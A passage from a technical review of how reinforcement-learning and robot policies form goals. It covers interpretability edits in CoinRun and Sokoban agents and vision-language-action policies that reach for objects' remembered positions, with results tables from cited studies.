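| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

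Hilton and colleagues reported no such edit for the coin. The network did once misidentify a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall as a coin, and the critic's estimated chance of success briefly rose from 95% to 98%. This does not show that the actor was heading for coins. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the network can split the increase in the estimate between them in many ways. In the researchers' example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimate unless the coin and the wall appear separately.

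The coin feature also responded strongly when the agent was moving right at full speed. This version of CoinRun displays the agent's speed as shaded squares in the top left of the screen. Coins never appeared in the left half, so the location of a response was enough to distinguish coins from speed. A network that flattens its feature maps can use that location, but one that averaged this feature over the whole map would mix up speed and coins unless other channels separated them.

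### Plans on the Sokoban board

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them back, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Several groups have inspected an agent called DRC, which combines convolution with memory. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each of its feature maps has one cell for each square of the board.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on one cell at a time. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the corresponding square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Adding the neighbouring cells barely improved the predictions, so the network stores each part of its plan at the matching position on the board. Over time, the plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards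 from the targets.

Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plan in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent took the short one without edits. Adding the probes' vectors at a few squares made the agent walk the long route in 90% to 99% of the levels, depending on the layer. Similar edits made it push a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of the same size succeeded at most about a third of the time. These edits changed the route to a target, not the final goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes changing the final goal as infeasible in this environment.

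Probes can read some information that has little influence on the agent, as with the probes for position in image classifiers. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps in advance, and editing the plan through it changed the move as intended 49% of the time. The probe for the agent's movements was also fairly accurate, but edits through it succeeded only 7% of the time.

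*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later gave a simpler description of the plan. It identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels". A high value in one of these channels at a given square means, for example, that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the path channels' stored values lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

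The convolutional filters extend the plan one square at a time. With $e$ for one step to the right and $p$ for the channel that represents moves to the right, a simplified version of one update is

$$p_{\text{new}}(u + e) = w\, p(u)$$

Because the same weight $w$ applies at every square, the network can build a plan wherever the boxes and targets are. Negative values at walls stop the plan and spread back along a blocked path, which allows another path to replace it. When two paths compete, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

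This process also gives the agent an unintended preference for whichever path connects first. The reward falls with every step, so the best plan is usually the shortest, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels record a path's length. Short paths usually connect first because the plan grows one square per convolution. In one specially built level, the researchers gave the network the beginnings of two paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to complete, and it chose the longer one. The architecture helps explain why the network favors the first path to connect rather than the shortest, although this rule concerns how to reach a target, not which target to seek.

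### Larger boards

The DRC network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the final stage flattens the feature maps, so it cannot accept a larger board.

In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final stage, which had about 800,000 parameters, with small probes whose outputs they combined over the whole board. The replacement had 135 parameters and chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. The convolutional layers did not need retraining.

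| Size of board | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 |

The levels came from outside the training data, and some also had more boxes. The planning method therefore worked beyond the coordinates used in training, though far from reliably.

Later work explained why such a small replacement was possible. The network selects the agent's next move at its current square, then uses pooling to copy that move to every cell of another channel, so the final stage does not need the agent's position. Flattening prevented the network from accepting larger boards, but the agent's goal did not depend on the separate weights that flattening gives each cell.

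A rule that is the same everywhere on the board can still have a limited range. The network solved simple zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, because the plan faded as it spread. If $w$ were 0.9 in the simplified update, for example, a value would fall to 35% of its original size after 10 squares and 4% after 30. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares and a different level of 40 by 40. Larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic or trap it in a loop.

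### The same architecture with different training

A few comparisons in these studies kept the architecture fixed and changed the training. Two of the 15 maze networks were trained with the cheese in the corner square or in a 2 by 2 region. Mini and colleagues report that neither pursued cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 region, unlike the networks with larger training regions. The same architecture could therefore support a corner goal with or without a broader attraction to cheese.

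Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of CoinRun levels. Two researchers judged an average of 84% of the features interpretable after training on 100,000 levels, compared with 20% after training on 100. A network trained on 100 levels focused on irrelevant background objects and seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted. The judgements were subjective, but the networks' performance supports them. Networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of new levels, compared with about 99% for those trained on 100,000. Convolution alone did not ensure that a network learned to detect useful objects.

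The Maze and Heist networks stored their targets differently, but they also differed in depth, game and number of targets, so the architecture is only one possible reason. Repeating an experiment with new seeds does not show whether the architecture is responsible. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four more DRC networks, which shows that this architecture reliably learns them in Sokoban, but they acknowledge that a transformer or another convolutional network might learn a different method.

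Other architectures can also represent space and plans. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary residual network, which has no memory. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes recovered a rough map of a grid world from a language model's activations. The probes' most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones, even on 15-by-15 grids. A network can represent a map of places without convolution, but a convolutional feature map makes this information easier to find and edit because each cell corresponds to a place in the image.

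## Robot policies: remembered positions and relative coordinates

Many recent robots use one large transformer to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers call such a policy a vision-language-action model, or VLA. They usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text, then train it to copy demonstrations of each task. Although most VLAs learn from demonstrations instead of reward, the same ambiguity arises. If the soup tin is in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the soup" and "reach for that place" require the same movements.

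### Moving the objects

The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects, positions, instructions or backgrounds. Policies that had succeeded in over 90% of the standard tests almost always failed when objects changed position. The highest success rate after this change was 38%, by the VLA π0.5 on the Goal suite. In one example, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm still grasped at the place where the bottle had been.

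*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made milder changes of seven kinds, including the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose. Layout changes lowered the success rate of a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 77.1%, and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 94.2% to 70.4%. For several policies, adding distracting objects lowered success only a little, while moving the target lowered it much more. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object.

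One of the tested policies, RIPT-VLA, starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. It did no better after layout changes (76.5%), as one would expect if reaching for the object's usual place earned the same reward in training as reaching for the object.

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of the original tests and 80.03% of the changed ones. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on the changed tests, and the best one in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reached 88.55%. These averages include tests with changes in lighting or image noise, which don't alter the correct movement.

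LIBERO-PRO's position test is harder because the requested object swaps places with another. A policy that repeats its training movements must therefore fail, as *APT* (2026) points out. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies on both benchmarks. The table shows their success rates, with the original scores averaged over all four suites.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, changed layout | LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions (Object suite) |
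|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8% | 72.6% | 0.6% |
| SmolVLA | 87.3% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| TurboVLA | 97.7% | 73.2% | 0.2% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 76.9% | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 85.8% | 16.6% |

### Wrong target or poor grasp

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, because a success rate cannot distinguish an arm that grasps skilfully at an object's old location from one that fumbles at the new one. On five tasks in which objects had swapped positions, five of the six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been, and where another object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

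A policy could have linked the old place to the scene or to the object's name. To find out which, the researchers kept a training scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the place they had learned for that scene. The other three usually went to the place where the requested object had been in its own demonstrations. All six had learned to go to a place, but the first three chose it based on the scene and the others usually chose it based on the object's name.

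Recording which object the robot grasps first also helps distinguish failures that receive the same score. With swapped positions, SmolVLA failed every test in both the Object and Spatial suites. It never closed its gripper on the requested object first in the Object suite, but did so 88.8% of the time in the Spatial suite. Most of its failures in the Spatial suite therefore came after it had reached the right object. It may have grasped the object badly or carried it to a remembered destination.

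Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, compared whole movements with the demonstrations, labelling 381 attempts by π0.5 at changed tasks. In 69% of attempts, the arm followed a familiar behaviour from the original task, another training task or a mixture of the two. In 27%, it did what the changed task required, at least approximately, and in only 4% its movements became incoherent. A second person labelled 117 of the attempts and mostly agreed. Another VLA, GR00T-N1.7, showed a similar pattern.

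When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the policies were not simply replaying fixed coordinates. In all nine tests where they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the object that had taken the target's place. This resembles the two-stage rule that could explain the Maze agents: go to the usual area, then head for whatever is there.

For the same reason, the policies reached fewer objects when the objects were moved farther. Zhang and colleagues also moved single objects to new spots and left their old places empty. When the move was shorter than 20 cm, π0-FAST reached 80% of the objects and π0.5 reached all of them. Beyond 30 cm, the rates fell to 3% for π0-FAST and 24% for π0.5.

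### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 occasionally succeeded, which suggested that it could find the named object but often did not act on that information. Its attention after fine-tuning on LIBERO supports this idea. The image patches showing a moved object received 6.4 times the average attention from the words for that object.

In π0.5, the elements that produce movements can get information from the instruction either by attending to its words directly or by attending to image patches that have attended to the words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately in 200 tests with swapped positions. They counted only grasps that no remembered position could explain, and the unmodified policy made 29 of these.

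| Blocked route | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Directly from the words | 64 of 200 |

The image route thus led the arm to the object, while the direct route pulled it back to the old position. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 tests when the direct route was blocked. Nothing in the demonstrations favored one route over the other during training.

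The researchers then adjusted the strength of both routes without retraining the network. The policy produces a movement by starting from random numbers and repeatedly correcting them. If $v$ is one such correction, $v_g$ the part of it that depends on the image route and $v_d$ the part that depends on the direct route, their method uses

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

On the Object suite with swapped positions, this raised the share of tests in which the arm reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Because no weights changed, the policy must already have been able to grasp many objects in new places, and had failed there because it was pursuing the wrong goal.

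This is one of the few cases in which changing a network's connections changed where an agent went. But the connections alone do not determine the goal. The older π0 uses the same pretrained vision-language network, yet blocking either route never made it reach the moved object. π0's attention had already stopped following named objects before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so its earlier training on robot data is a likely cause.

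### The robot's own position as a cue

Most robot policies also receive proprioceptive input, which consists of the robot's joint angles or the position of its hand. This input can turn a relative task into an absolute one. Suppose the hand is at height $z$ and has to move down to a table at height $h$. A camera on the wrist shows the remaining distance, $h - z$. If the table was always 80 cm high in training, the policy can also calculate this distance from its own position, as $80 - z$. Any mixture of the two fits the demonstrations:

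$$\Delta z = \alpha(h - z) + (1 - \alpha)(80 - z) = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha)80 - z$$

The hand ends at height $\alpha h + (1 - \alpha)80$. With a table at 72 cm, it reaches the table if $\alpha = 1$, stops 4 cm above it if $\alpha = 0.5$, and stops at the old height if $\alpha = 0$.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested this with a real robot that had to put a pen in a holder. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations with the table at 80 cm and ran 30 trials at each of three table heights.

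| Input | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and the robot's own position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the position corrected for the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same, with random errors of up to 5 cm added to the reported height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that the robot succeeded in every trial once the researchers corrected the position it received. This means that it could work at the new heights and cope with the changed images, and that the absolute position signal had caused the failures.

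Removing proprioceptive input also helped when objects were moved sideways. The pen holder was always in the same place in training. When the researchers moved it by 5 or 10 cm, π0 with wide-angle cameras succeeded in 0% of trials with the input and 58% without it. Removing the input also raised ACT's success rate from 8% to 52% and Diffusion Policy's from 0% to 53%, so the effect did not depend on one architecture. Ordinary performance did not fall, as the average score on LIBERO was 93.8% with the input and 94.5% without it.

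Cameras can also provide an absolute frame. An overhead camera shows the table from a fixed position, while a wrist camera moves with the hand, like the agent-centred views in games. For policies with wide-angle wrist cameras and no proprioceptive input, removing the overhead camera raised the success rate from 58% to 100% when the pen holder had been moved, and from 0% to 80% when the holder was 20 cm from its old place.

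Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks but did not report where the arm went when it failed. Their results show that absolute position information caused many failures, but not how many of the failed attempts were competent reaches for the old position.

Changing the arm's starting pose also alters the robot's proprioceptive input, its sense of its own position, while leaving the objects in place. In tests by Fei and colleagues, this lowered π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%. The arm also looked different in the camera images, so proprioceptive input may not be the only cause. The problem is solvable, since the policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 96.2% of the tests with a changed starting pose.

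### Absolute and relative actions

A policy can also depend on position through the format of its actions. A policy usually plans several steps at once, and *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to express those steps. Suppose the robot's hand is 30 cm from its base and has to reach a cup 50 cm from the base in four equal steps.

| Format | Measured from | Planned actions |
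|---|---|---|
| Absolute | the robot's base | 35, 40, 45, 50 |
| Relative | the hand's position when the policy makes the plan | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| Delta | the hand's position at each step | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

If the hand and the cup both move 10 cm further from the robot's base, all the absolute actions change and the relative actions stay the same. The output of a policy with absolute actions therefore has to depend on where the hand is relative to the base, even if the task depends only on the hand's distance to the cup.

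Zhao and colleagues compared action formats after removing proprioceptive input. All the policies succeeded in every trial under training conditions. With relative hand movements, the robot succeeded in 98% of trials at new table heights and 58% when the pen holder was moved. With absolute hand positions, it failed every trial in both cases.

Actions expressed as relative changes in joint angles also failed completely in both tests, because they are relative for the joints but not for the hand. The same change in angle moves the hand by different amounts in different poses. Turning a straight 1-metre arm by 10 degrees moves the hand about 17 cm, but only about 9 cm if the arm is folded to half that length.

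Other comparisons favour relative formats. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) found that delta actions consistently outperformed absolute ones across robots, tasks and networks. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) found similarly that a whole-body robot did best with movements expressed from its own point of view. Both comparisons measured performance, so the advantage could come from easier learning rather than a different goal.

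A policy that outputs relative actions can still have a place goal. If it has access to the hand's position, it can subtract that from a remembered position and output the difference as a relative movement.

### Changing the robot's coordinates

A designer can also make a policy equivariant to changes in the robot's own coordinates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy*, have the network predict a movement $\phi$ along the camera's axes. A fixed formula then converts it into a target for the hand. Leaving out the hand's rotation, the formula is

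$$p_{\text{target}} = p_{\text{hand}} + R\phi$$

where $R$ rotates directions from the camera's axes to those of the robot's base. Suppose that new base coordinates rotate every position by $Q$ and shift it by $v$. The hand is then at $Qp_{\text{hand}} + v$, and $R$ becomes $QR$. If the network's output stays the same, the new target is

$$Qp_{\text{hand}} + v + QR\phi = Qp_{\text{target}} + v$$

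This is the same physical point as before. The network receives camera positions only in relative form so that its output stays the same.

The researchers trained four versions of a policy on a simulated UR5 arm, all with the same network but different action coordinates. They then switched to a Fanuc arm, moved its base and changed how its hand coordinates were defined.

| What the network predicts | UR5 | Fanuc, no further training | Fanuc, after 50 demonstrations |
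|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position relative to the base | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Hand position relative to the camera | 72% | 0% | 52% |
| Movement along the hand's axes | 98% | 0% | 92% |
| Movement along the camera's axes | 98% | 94% | 98% |

The failures on the new arm could occur even if the learned goal is right. If the new hand's axes are rotated relative to the old hand's, a command that was correct for the old hand moves the new one in the wrong direction.

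The researchers also tested a real robot on putting three items in a box and closing it, moving the robot's base in ten trials. Their policy completed the task in nine of these trials, and π0 completed it in none. π0 put individual items in the box in five to eight trials but always failed to close it, which Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute to its use of joint angles. The two policies also differed in network and earlier training, so this comparison is less controlled than the simulated one.

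This symmetry applies to the robot's coordinates, not to the objects. A policy can satisfy it exactly and still move toward a remembered place in the camera image, as with the symmetries of whole scenes.

### Narrow training data

The rival explanation is that policies learn place goals because the demonstrations hardly vary. Chen, Hou and colleagues provide strong evidence that variety matters. When they increased the share of the original data used for training from 25% to 100%, success with swapped positions stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. They then added mirrored and shifted scenes in which the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on matching pairs of scenes together. This raised the average success of π0.5 with swapped positions from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, varied training raised success at new positions from 3 of 40 trials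 to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases.

Varying the scenes helped only when the image made clear which movement was required. Mirroring scenes in the Object suite from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Adding a shift or mirroring from left to right avoided this drop.

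The results of Fei and colleagues also fit this explanation. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations that varied the camera but not the arm's starting pose. Its success rate with new camera views was 92.8%, compared with 55.6% for a similar policy without this training. With new starting poses, its success rate was only 30.3%, compared with 21.7% for the other policy.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to varying data and coordinates separately. They trained a policy with proprioceptive input on 30 demonstrations at each table height from 75 to 84 cm, for the usual total of 300. Its success rate at 72 and 90 cm was only 11.7%, compared with 98.3% for a policy trained at a single height without proprioceptive input. Removing the input therefore helped far more than adding this amount of variety. However, both test heights lay outside the varied range, and the researchers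 did not report a policy that combined varied data with no proprioceptive input.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) found in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* that training with more varied object positions did not solve the problem in a simulated task. The arm had to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. They trained SmolVLA with the objects placed either in small regions or anywhere on the table, and measured how often it grasped any object and how often it grasped the right one.

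| Placement in training and testing | Right object grasped | Any object grasped |
|---|---|---|
| Small regions | 90% | 98% |
| Large regions | 41% | 50% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% |

When objects could be placed anywhere, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help SmolVLA and improved π0.5 only from 4% to 6%. But SmolVLA rarely grasped anything in these tests, and it succeeded only 15% of the time even with a single object on the table. Poor skill therefore accounts for part of the failure, and the test provides little evidence about which goal the policy had learned.

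Another of their experiments separates goal from skill better. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during testing, so every object and every region was familiar. SmolVLA grasped the right object in 44% of tests with familiar object-region pairings and in none with new pairings. In the tests with new pairings, it still grasped some object 31% of the time, but its hand ended near the right object only 2% of the time. These policies used relative hand movements, so relative actions did not prevent them from tying objects to places. They also received the arm's joint angles, and Emukpere and colleagues did not test whether removing that input would help.
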